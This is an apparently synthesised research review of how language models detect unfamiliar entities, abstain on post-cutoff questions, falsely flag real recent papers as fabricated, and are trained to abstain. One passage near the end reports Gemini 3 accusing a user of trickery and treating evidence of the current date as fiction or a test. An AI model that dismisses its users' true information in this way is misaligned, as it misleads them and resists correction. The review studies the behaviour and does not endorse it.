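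The same study shows that a signal may have little effect if a model isn't trained to act on it. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could tell real entities from invented ones in all four model families tested. Yet the largest models from three of these families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never refused in 1,600 answers each, including 400 about invented entities. Gemma-4-12B did refuse, but far more often for real people (52% to 64% of the time, depending on their profession) than for real cities (3%). This pattern looks more like caution about biographies than a direct response to missing knowledge.

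Evidence from larger models is limited. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the original finding to languages other than English and reports entity features across layers 4 to 10, but in the same small model. Brzezinka's twelve models have at most 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3.5 35B, where their small network again made better decisions than the margin, by 6.3 percentage points on average. Even these models are small compared with today's leading models, whose developers may also have trained them more heavily to abstain. Results from many models support the general idea that a signal precedes the answer, but the specific latents and layers may not carry over to larger ones.

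### An obscure old entity

The signal probably tracks failed recall rather than newness, so it should also activate for a minor athlete of the 1970s. Ferrando and colleagues found it by sorting entities by whether the model could recall facts about them, regardless of date. The latents they chose are therefore the ones that best detect failed recall, whatever the cause.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested obscure entities in four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked each model who or what an entity was and measured how concentrated the activity inside a layer was at the end of the question. For athletes, this measure separated famous names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. It was much worse at separating obscure real athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82. Even that partial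 separation may reflect oddities in the form of the invented names rather than any memory of the real athletes.

Familiarity can also come in degrees. In Brzezinka's larger study, the probe's score rose with the number of people who read an entity's Polish Wikipedia page, but mainly in the models with extra training on Polish text. For the two models that the study could compare before and after this training, the correlation between score and readership rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. The names were the same each time, so the change must come from the added training text.

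The schoolmaster of Little Snoring and GPT-6 Astra should therefore produce similar signals in a model whose training data ends in August 2025. The signal alone is not enough to establish that either one is newer than that data.

### A new entity with a familiar-sounding name

New things often have names made from familiar parts. The example model's training data includes a great deal about earlier GPT models, and "Astra" is an ordinary Latin word. The model may register the full name as unfamiliar, or it may respond to the familiar parts.

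The "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" examples show that Gemma 2 2B can register a change of a single letter or number in a famous name. Brzezinka's invented athletes had names like "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the Bielik models still separated them from famous athletes with AUROCs of about 0.95 to 0.98. But small changes to very famous names may be easy to detect because the model has seen the correct versions so often.

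The new songs were harder to identify as unfamiliar. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity latent was active on 22% of them, perhaps because their titles contained familiar phrases. If a new song has exactly the same title as an old one, the model can't tell them apart by name. It needs other details from the question, such as the name of a singer who never recorded the old song.

The name of a new product version is partly familiar, and neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Brzezinka included such names. A model could recognise "GPT" strongly enough to suppress a refusal and then describe GPT-6 Astra with facts about GPT-5, much as Claude recognised Karpathy and attributed someone else's paper to him. The familiar part could also help, because a model that knows of GPT-4 and GPT-5 could infer that GPT-6 came later. That inference would be evidence of newness, but it would come from reasoning about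 the version numbers rather than from the unfamiliarity signal.

### A familiar entity with a new fact

The signal fails most clearly when the entity is well known and only the answer has changed. A model can answer "When did LeBron James start playing?" from memory, but the answer to "When did LeBron James last play?" may depend on a game from last week. Both questions start with the same words, and later words can't affect earlier activations, so the activations at the end of the name are identical and no latent read there can be used to distinguish the questions.

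A signal at the end of the question could, in principle, predict whether the model will answer incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such latents in the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, and found one that separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, this latent was most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea that something is unknown. But it may miss outdated facts, because the model still has an answer for those.

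*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a range of existing detectors mix together uncertainty, falsehood and refusal, and that none isolates the case in which a model is fluent and confident because its knowledge is out of date. The paper looks for a separate internal signal that a fact has probably changed. It reports that triggering searches with this signal takes fewer searches than triggering them with uncertainty, for similar accuracy. The signal can't contain the new fact, but it might reflect how often that type of fact changes, since a model can learn from old text that champions and chief executives get replaced.

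Familiarity with a name doesn't guarantee that a model knows even the old facts. In Brzezinka's study of the Bielik models, all four sizes clearly separated famous athletes from invented ones. But under a strict test that required five correct answers out of five, the models, from smallest to largest, were reliable about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient test, which forgave omissions and answers that were cut short, raised these numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often recognized an athlete and then added invented achievements.

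### Separating newness from unfamiliarity

The signal measures whether the model recognises a name. It appears for old entities that the model never learned about, is unreliable for new entities whose names resemble old ones, and does not appear when there is a new fact about a familiar entity. It will detect some new entities because many of them are unfamiliar, but it does not show whether something happened after the cutoff.

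A model might still have a second signal that tracks newness, but many common experiments couldn't show whether it does. Suppose researchers train a probe on easy old questions, which the model answers correctly, and post-cutoff questions, which it gets wrong. The probe could succeed by detecting correctness, unfamiliar names or a year such as 2026 in the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes two controls. The first is to add obscure pre-cutoff questions that the model also gets wrong, so it no longer gets every old question right. The second is to train a separate classifier on features of the question alone, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. The probe is evidence of something inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier.

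A test for newness could adapt both controls by pairing each new entity with an obscure old one of the same type, keeping only pairs about which the model can recall nothing, and removing every temporal cue from the questions. Researchers would then check whether a probe identifies the new member of each pair better than a classifier that sees only the names. This comparison matters because a name's spelling can reveal a lot. In Brzezinka's larger study, a classifier that used only short sequences of letters told real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes. Brzezinka also recommends using post-cutoff entities as a control, because they are real names that a model can't have learned.

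A stricter test would compare two versions of one model with different training cutoffs. The name of an entity that became famous between the two cutoffs would be new to the earlier version and familiar to the later one. The name of an obscure older entity that the later version's added training text never mentions would be unfamiliar to both. If the signal only measures unfamiliarity, it should be similar for both names in the earlier version and change only for the first name in the later one. If the earlier version could distinguish the two entities after researchers had ruled out clues in the names, it would have a signal of newness that these experiments have not found.

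## What models do with post-cutoff questions when they cannot search

A model's internal signals help a user only if they change the response. Suppose a model has no search tool and its training data ends before anyone had written about GPT-6 Astra. If a user asks how many tokens GPT-6 Astra can take in at once, the model may invent a number, decline to answer, or falsely deny that OpenAI has such a model.

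Abstention is the easiest of these to measure because a program can count responses such as "I don't know". The same tests show roughly how often models invent answers. The most detailed figures on false denial come from a narrower task, in which models judge whether academic citations are genuine.

### 1,713 questions from the news

*LLMLagBench* tests models on 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025. The researchers, from the University of Lodz, sampled about 80,000 news items and grouped them by story. They had DeepSeek-V3 write about 8,400 candidate questions, then checked each one by hand and kept those whose answers nobody could have known before the news broke. They accepted questions such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, but rejected questions about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which a model can answer without any news.

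Each model received the same instructions to answer concisely, without comments or speculation, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. This makes abstaining about as easy as it can be. Ordinary users rarely offer that option, so models may invent more answers for them.

DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, giving 2 for a full match with the reference answer, 1 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared 500 of these grades with those of two people and found close agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for one person and 0.83 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 identified the responses in which a model declined to answer or evaded the question.

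### How changepoints reveal an effective cutoff

If a model's knowledge stops at some date, its scores should drop there. The researchers put each model's scores in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find *changepoints*, the dates at which the average score shifts. The algorithm divides the sequence into segments so as to make a total cost as small as possible. For shifts in an average, a common choice is:

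total cost = sum of squared differences between each score and its segment's average + penalty × number of changepoints

Suppose ten scores of 2 come before ten scores of 0. As one segment, they average 1, and each score differs from that average by 1, for a total difference of 20. Splitting them in the middle reduces the total to zero but adds one penalty, so the algorithm places a changepoint there if the penalty is less than 20. The penalty stops it from adding a changepoint for every lucky guess.

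The last changepoint is a reasonable estimate of the effective cutoff, but earlier ones are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's average score falls from 1.25 to 0.93 at a changepoint in February 2023, then to 0.05 at another in December 2024. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text. But models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, have a changepoint in February 2023, and it would be odd if all nine had changed their training data at the same point. The questions may get harder around then, or the web data that all these companies use may get sparser.

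### Abstention before and after the cutoff

Some models abstain on almost everything, so the table sets each model's abstentions on new events beside its abstentions on older ones.

| Model | Last changepoint | Abstained on earlier events | Abstained on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | May 2024 | about 1% | 46.1% |
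| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | about 4% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | January 2025 | about 8% | 77% |
| Ministral 8B | January 2023 | about 65% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | about 37% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | January 2023 | about 45% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | about 27% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | about 17% | 99% |

*LLMLagBench* gives exact rates on earlier events for only a few models. The approximate rates are calculated from each model's overall rate, assuming the questions cover the period evenly. For Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-120B, the calculated rates are within one percentage point of the published ones.

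GPT-4o and Ministral 8B abstained at similar rates on questions about later events but at very different rates on earlier ones. GPT-4o abstained on about one in six of the earlier questions and nearly all of the later ones, so its abstentions separate the two periods well, although failed recall alone could produce that pattern. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, abstained on about two thirds of the earlier questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is an even clearer case of general caution, or perhaps general ignorance. It abstained on 87% of all questions, and its scores were so low throughout that the algorithm found no changepoint.

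Of the two Gemma models, the larger abstained far more often on later events. *LLMLagBench* concludes that small models are more likely to invent answers about recent events. That doesn't hold across developers, since Ministral 8B abstained almost three times as often as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Post-training probably matters more than size. Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. A Polish team trained a version of the same model further as part of the PLLuM family. That version earned full marks on 20 of 252 post-cutoff questions and partial marks on another 27, so it must have attempted at least 47. *LLMLagBench* attributes such isolated successes to guessing or grading errors.

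### How many answers were inventions

*LLMLagBench* doesn't report how often models invent answers, but its figures put limits on the rate. After the changepoint, GPT-OSS-120B answered 67.8% of the questions, and its average score was 0.19. Any answer with some merit scores at least 1, so at most 19% of the questions can have earned marks. The model therefore gave worthless answers to at least 49% of the questions.

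The same calculation gives at least 73% for Gemma 3 4B and at least 41% for Gemma 3 27B. For Claude Sonnet 4 the rate is at most about 5%, because the model answered so few of the questions, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash it can't be much above 1%. These joint error rates count wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a large share of the few answers the cautious models gave could still be wrong.

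Some of the worthless answers may be outdated facts or false denials rather than inventions. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). A model might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and the paper warns that the grader could give this reply a high score because it sounds reasonable.

A response that abstains can also contain false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and examined 64 of the responses in which they abstained. In 23 of these, the model also made specific claims about related concepts. In 11 of those 23, or 17% of all 64, some of the claims were false or referred to other things that don't exist. The *LLMLagBench* prompt forbids additional comments, so that test would rarely show this. The concepts in *PhantomBench* are fictitious rather than new, but a model that says it hasn't heard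 of GPT-6 Astra could similarly add false details about GPT-5.

### Stated, self-reported and detected cutoffs

The researchers also asked each model for its own cutoff, and the answers were often far too early, as with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
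| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

*LLMLagBench* gives Grok 4's answer about its own training cutoff as November 2023 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are about a year too early. xAI's own documentation no longer lists Grok 4, but *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, a page for Oracle's cloud customers, confirms that the cutoff was November 2024.

*LLMLagBench* lists a stated cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but OpenAI's developer specifications (*gpt-oss-120b*) give 1 June 2024 and its model card (*gpt-oss*) gives June 2024. The detected cutoff, 3 September 2023, is therefore about nine months before the stated one, rather than ten. Part of this gap may be an artefact of the questions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models have a changepoint on the same day.

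The models didn't use their self-reported cutoffs to decide when to abstain. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, so if it had compared dates, it would have abstained on every question about later events. It abstained on only 5.9% of the questions up to September 2023. Grok 4 abstained on 6.5% of those up to November 2024, about a year after the cutoff it gave. This fits the evidence that abstention depends on failed recall. Correcting what a model says about its cutoff might therefore do little to change its answers, unless the model also learns to compare dates.

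### Asking a model whether an event is new

Another approach is to ask the model directly about each event. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, wanted to study how GPT-4o-mini judges false claims when it cannot rely on memory, so they chose 20 topics from fact-checks published after the model's October 2023 cutoff. For each topic, they asked GPT-4o-mini what year the event took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, which facts it could recall and whether the event came after its cutoff.

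The model classified eight of the events as post-cutoff, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. For these it recalled no facts and gave the lowest possible confidence. For the other 12 it reported reliable knowledge, with a confidence of 4 out of 5.

Eight out of 20 makes the result look worse than it is, because many of the other 12 were recurring topics that a model trained on data up to 2023 knows a lot about, such as climate change, COVID-19 and conspiracy theories about 5G. But the eight supposedly new events also included "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases", which is a recurring topic too.

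The probe is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini recognises new events. It relies on the model's own reports, which the researchers did not check against its training data or its answers to factual questions about the events. They also included no specific events from before the cutoff, such as an earlier Olympics or bridge collapse, so they could not measure how often the model wrongly labels older events as new. The model may also be wrong about its cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-4o-mini gave its cutoff as October 2021, two years before the date OpenAI states. If it compared events with that date, it would correctly label the Paris Olympics as new but would also wrongly label everything from 2022 as new.

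The model's reports do seem somewhat related to its behaviour. In a second probe, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini on what basis it could judge each of 800 false claims about the eight events. It reported no reliable basis for 398 and general knowledge for 370. General knowledge would be enough, for example, to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, without any information about the 2024 meeting. The researchers later had the model play various American adults and rate a sample of the claims for believability from 1 to 7. On average, it rated true claims 1.27 points above the false claims for which it had reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above those for which it had reported no basis. One possible explanation is that the reports reflected real gaps in the model's knowledge. Another is that the model reported having a basis whenever a claim sounded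 absurd, and later rated the same claims as less believable.

### Real papers that models called fabricated

A question about an event usually assumes that the event happened. Asking whether something is real tests more directly whether a model will falsely deny that it exists. This is a practical problem in academic publishing, where conferences now use software to look for citations that language models have made up. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect these citations.

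Each model received a citation's details, such as its title, authors, conference and year. Without access to any database, it judged the citation valid or hallucinated, or replied that it was uncertain. The real citations came from DBLP, an index of computer science publications. The researchers produced most of the false ones by altering real records or having a language model write plausible new citations.

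The main test used papers from 2021 to 2023. A second set had 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 false citations. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of real papers that a model flagged as hallucinated, excluding those it was uncertain about.

| Model | Cutoff, according to Kim and colleagues | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |
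| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | October 2024 or earlier | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Large | Mid-2025 or earlier | 25.0% | 79.3% |
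| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | June 2025 or earlier | 55.1% | 88.7% |

Eight of the 12 models flagged more than half of the real recent papers. Some of them also caught a larger share of the recent false citations than of the older ones, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, caught 94% of the recent ones and 61% of the older ones.

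False positives matter a lot because most citations are real. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of hallucinated citations. If a conference used GPT-5.1 to check 1,000 citations of recent papers, 20 of them hallucinated, the model would flag about 19 of the 20 along with about 744 real ones. Those 744 flags would wrongly suggest that the papers don't exist or were cited with incorrect details.

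These rates overstate false denial in the strict sense, because "hallucinated" also covers real papers cited with the wrong authors or conference. A model may have flagged a real paper over one of those details rather than its existence. In a separate experiment, a model's false-positive rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points across four versions of the prompt, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A prompt that asks a model to look for fabrications also invites more suspicion than an ordinary question that mentions a new paper.

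### Whether the cutoff explains the errors

Many of the papers from 2024 and 2025 appeared before some of the models' cutoffs. For example, Qwen3-235B has a cutoff of June 2025, so its training data could have included most of them, yet it flagged 80.9%. The flagging is therefore due partly to sparse knowledge of recent papers and partly to the cutoff itself. Kim and colleagues also ran a small test of 60 citations, including preprints from 2026, which are newer than almost all the cutoffs, and found the same rise in false positives.

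To isolate the effect of the cutoff, one study compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, 11 months later than GPT-5.1's.

| Real papers | Flagged by GPT-5.1 | Flagged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and earlier | 56.2% | 28.0% |
| 2025 | 99.3% | 56.8% |

GPT-5.1 flagged about 138 of the 139 real papers from 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 did much better in both periods, probably because it recognised more of the papers. It never answered that it was uncertain, so it didn't improve by becoming more cautious. However, the two models differ in more than their training data. GPT-5.4 also still flagged more than a quarter of the papers from before its cutoff, so updating a model's knowledge wouldn't be enough.

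The two Claude models flagged recent papers no more often than older ones. Kim and colleagues inferred from Claude Opus 4.7's release date that its cutoff was October 2025 at the latest, but Anthropic says the model's reliable knowledge reaches January 2026. If so, the test contained no papers from after this model's cutoff, and the model may have flagged few papers because it remembered them.

Another experiment suggests that memory is only part of the explanation. The researchers gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for each paper's authors and conference. They counted a paper as recalled if the model's list of authors overlapped enough with the real one.

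| Model | Papers recalled | Papers flagged as hallucinated | Recalled papers accepted | Other papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | – | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 91% | 84% |

GPT-5.1 seems to treat its failure to recall a paper as evidence that the paper is false. Opus 4.7 accepted most papers even when it couldn't name the authors, but it still caught 72% of the false citations among the recent ones. Kim and colleagues read this as a sign of good calibration. That may be right, but listing a paper's authors is a strict test of memory. A model could fail it and still recognize the full citation, much as GPT-5 could pick out share prices that it said it didn't know.

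DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the one recent model from another company in these follow-up tests. It flagged 36% of the real papers in one sample, compared with 93% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Sonnet 4.6 on the same sample. Lower rates of false denial may therefore extend beyond Anthropic's models, although this is only one example.

The rates also change over time for the same named model. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the older papers rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, with the same prompt and settings. That rise is much larger than the difference between older and newer papers, so small differences between models in these tables mean little.

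### Reminding a model that it has a cutoff

Kim and colleagues then added a short note to the prompt. They reminded the model that its training data has a cutoff, without giving the date, and told it to answer "uncertain" if the citation might be newer than its data or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

| Model | Real recent papers flagged, without the note | Real recent papers flagged, with the note | Uncertain about recent citations, with the note | Uncertain about older citations, with the note |
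|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The false-positive rate dropped to zero for two of the models, but they had almost stopped giving verdicts. Qwen3-235B was uncertain about all but one of the 448 recent citations, and GPT-5.1 about all but 25. The share of older citations they were uncertain about also rose, from 0.2% to 95.3% for Qwen3-235B and from 0% to 52.7% for GPT-5.1.

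If "uncertain" counts as flagging a citation as possibly new, the last two columns show recall and the false-alarm rate. Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, with 49% recall and about 9% false alarms. Among the real recent papers on which it still gave a verdict, the share it wrongly flagged fell by about half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no false alarms but only 19% recall, and it still wrongly flagged nearly half of the real recent papers on which it gave a verdict.

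The note combines two reasons for uncertainty, that a paper may be too new and that the model can't recall it. A model that followed the second part would also be uncertain about obscure older papers, which may explain some of the false alarms. A note that gave the actual cutoff date and left out recall would have better tested whether models can compare dates. Each citation contains a year, so the comparison should be easy.

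A prompt can lead some models to abstain where they would otherwise have made a false denial, although it had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the prompt, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B also stopped giving verdicts on many older papers. Anyone adding such a prompt should first test it on both old and new questions, because the same wording affected the four models very differently.

These experiments don't cover the leading models of late 2026. The newest models with results on recent papers are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. There seem to be no published measurements of invention, abstention or false denial on post-cutoff questions for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Developers have good reason to expect the problem to continue in some form. xAI, for example, tells customers that Grok doesn't know about current events unless they turn on its search tools.

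### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can also reject the correct date when a user states it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and told it that the year was 2025. Karpathy wrote that the model "refused to believe me" (quoted in The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it could search the web. It then said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock" (quoted in BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*).

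Other users found the same tendency in the summaries of Gemini's reasoning that Google shows them. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the writer of a newsletter about recent events in AI describes asking the model to edit a draft. The summary showed Gemini treating the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Gemini still edited the draft as asked, so the writer would not have noticed this without the summary.

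This resembles the difference between the year a model implies and the year it states. Gemini could read and repeat the date it was shown, but its reasoning still treated 2024 as the present and anything later as fiction, a prediction or a test. Suspecting a test has some basis, because developers do give models invented scenarios, but a model can use that suspicion to dismiss any evidence that the world has changed.

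Gemini 3 Pro was still doing this almost three months later. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present (2026)*, another user describes asking it who led the US Department of War, with search turned on and a prompt that gave the date as 12 February 2026. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning included the conclusion that the search results' mention of a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire". When the same user asked about the leading language models, Gemini's reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both already available, as speculative future models.

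These are anecdotes about one model, and nobody has published how often this behavior occurs. The second user reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after using much of its reasoning to consider whether the news was real.

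## Training models to abstain on what they never learned

Reminding GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B that they have a cutoff made them uncertain about many old papers as well as new ones. Training offers finer control because a developer can reward different responses to thousands of individual questions. Usually, the developer asks the model questions with verified answers and labels each one "known" if the model gets it right and "unknown" if it doesn't. The developer then trains the model to answer the known questions and abstain on the unknown ones.

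The labels apply to only one model. A question that a small model gets wrong may be easy for a larger one, so training the larger model on the small one's labels would make it refuse questions it could have answered.

### R-Tuning and learned confidence

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this approach. It keeps the correct answer in every training example, but adds an expression of uncertainty after the answer if the question was beyond the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reported that the trained models also expressed uncertainty on tasks outside the training set. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) got much worse results when they used the method to add new facts to a model.

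In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, instead of training them to say "I don't know". A product could then abstain when the estimate is too low. The researchers graded answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmark datasets, then used the grades to train Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B.

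A probe that read the models' existing activations worked well for multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended ones. The best method also trained a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, and asked the model, as a yes-or-no question, whether the answer was correct. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking a model how confident it was, and the gains slowed after about 5,000. Penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and actual share of correct answers, from 29.9% to 10.8%.

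The estimates generalised fairly well. They were about as good on social science as on other subjects, even though the training set contained almost none of it, and they transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They were also lower for questions with no known answer. But Kapoor and colleagues didn't test whether the estimates worked on events after the training data ended.

### No questions from the future

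A developer can't collect real questions about next year's events. If the pretraining text ends in May and post-training takes place in July, the developer can write questions about June's news and train the model to abstain on them, but a few weeks of news is a small sample of what people will ask about over the next year or two. These questions also become training text, so a model that has seen a new product's name in fifty examples, each followed by "I don't know", may no longer treat that name as unfamiliar.

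Developers therefore need a substitute for post-cutoff questions.

| Substitute | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | The rules of an imaginary sport | Unlimited supply, and no model can know the answer | May teach a model that unfamiliar things don't exist |
| Recent real events held out of pretraining | News from the month before post-training | Realistic names and questions | Small supply that soon goes out of date |
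| A simulated timeline | The results of a fictional 2034 World Cup | The developer chooses which events the model learns about and when they happen | Simulated news may differ from real news |

Invented entities work well for teaching a model the general skill of abstaining when it can't recall an answer. But the model should explain its abstention differently for an invented sport than for one that started last month, and training only on invented entities doesn't teach it that difference.

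Recent real events are better for testing than for training, although the tests also go out of date. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that one such dataset covers changes from 2021 to 2023, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as the UK's leader, which newer models have already learned. Falsifying old facts avoids this problem but creates contradictions. For example, telling Llama-3.1-8B that the UK was in Oceania conflicted with what it had learned about European football. After such changes, the model answered only 17.9% of related questions correctly.

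### A simulated world from 2030 to 2035

Zheng and colleagues instead had a language model generate fictional future events with the same structure as the Wikidata records of real events, such as elections and hurricanes. The resulting dataset, ParallelEvents, covers 41 events or groups of events dated 2030 to 2035, including a UK general election, several natural disasters and a full 2034 FIFA World Cup. Two people checked the events for consistency, such as whether a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed. They discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events and edited about 35% of the entities in the rest. The work took about 350 hours.

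The project mainly aims to teach models new facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote fictional news articles about the events, and the researchers trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on the articles by next-token prediction. The next stage used pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

| Subject of the question | Preferred response | Rejected response |
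|---|---|---|
| A fact from the articles | The correct answer, often with reasoning | An outdated or invented answer, or an abstention |
| A detail missing from the articles, such as the temperature during a hurricane | What the model knows about the event, and that it lacks this detail | An invented detail |
| Another invented event, dated 2030–2035 | That the model has no record of such an event | A confident invention |
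| Another invented event, dated 2036 or later | That the event postdates the model's cutoff of December 2035 | A confident invention |

The last two rows distinguish an event that should appear in the training data, if it was real and important, from one that couldn't appear there. The response about having no record also avoids falsely denying that the event happened.

The training method, *direct preference optimisation*, compares the model with a copy from before this stage:

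change for a response = log(its probability now ÷ its probability in the copy)

loss = −log σ(β × (change for the preferred response − change for the rejected response))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the difference between the two changes affects the loss. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Abstention is the preferred response for unknown events and can be the rejected response for facts in the articles, so the model can't reduce the loss much by abstaining on everything.

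### Results in the simulated world

After training on 542 facts, Llama correctly answered about 74% of questions about the new events, Olmo 65%, and Gemma 79%. The best method that supplied facts in the prompt instead of training on them scored 64% with Llama. A separate abstention test had 258 questions about details and events that the training data left out.

| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after training on event data only | Abstained after further training on general data |
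|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

The general data came from Tülu 3, a public collection of examples of good and bad responses. With both kinds of data, abstention rose by two points for Llama and eight for Gemma, but fell by eleven for Olmo.

The training achieved more than these changes suggest. Before training, the models knew nothing about any of the simulated events, so abstaining on every question about them would have been correct. Afterwards, they had to answer questions about some events and abstain on questions about others that sounded similar. In a smaller test with 150 facts, a Llama model trained only on the articles, without the pairs, abstained just 1.4% of the time.

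How often training switched between the event pairs and the Tülu data greatly affected abstention. With a switch at every step, Llama answered 89.5% of questions about the new events but abstained on only 2.9% of the unanswerable ones. Switching every 100 steps lowered the first figure to 77.9% and raised the second to 82.9%. Choosing a model only by its accuracy on the new events would therefore favor the version that almost never abstains. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the faster mixing diluted the examples of abstention.

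### Whether the training transfers to real events

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only in synthetic settings, and they report no results on real post-cutoff questions. They also combine all abstentions into one score, so the results can't show whether a trained model gives the right reason for abstaining, such as having no record of a 2033 earthquake or being unable to know about one in 2037.

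The simulated cutoff would also cause wrong answers in real use. Llama 3.1's real training text runs to about the end of 2023, and the simulated articles begin in 2030. If a user asked about a real earthquake in 2026, a model that had learned the December 2035 cutoff would place the earthquake well before that date. It would respond, as trained, that it has no record of such an event, when in fact the event is too recent to be in its training data.

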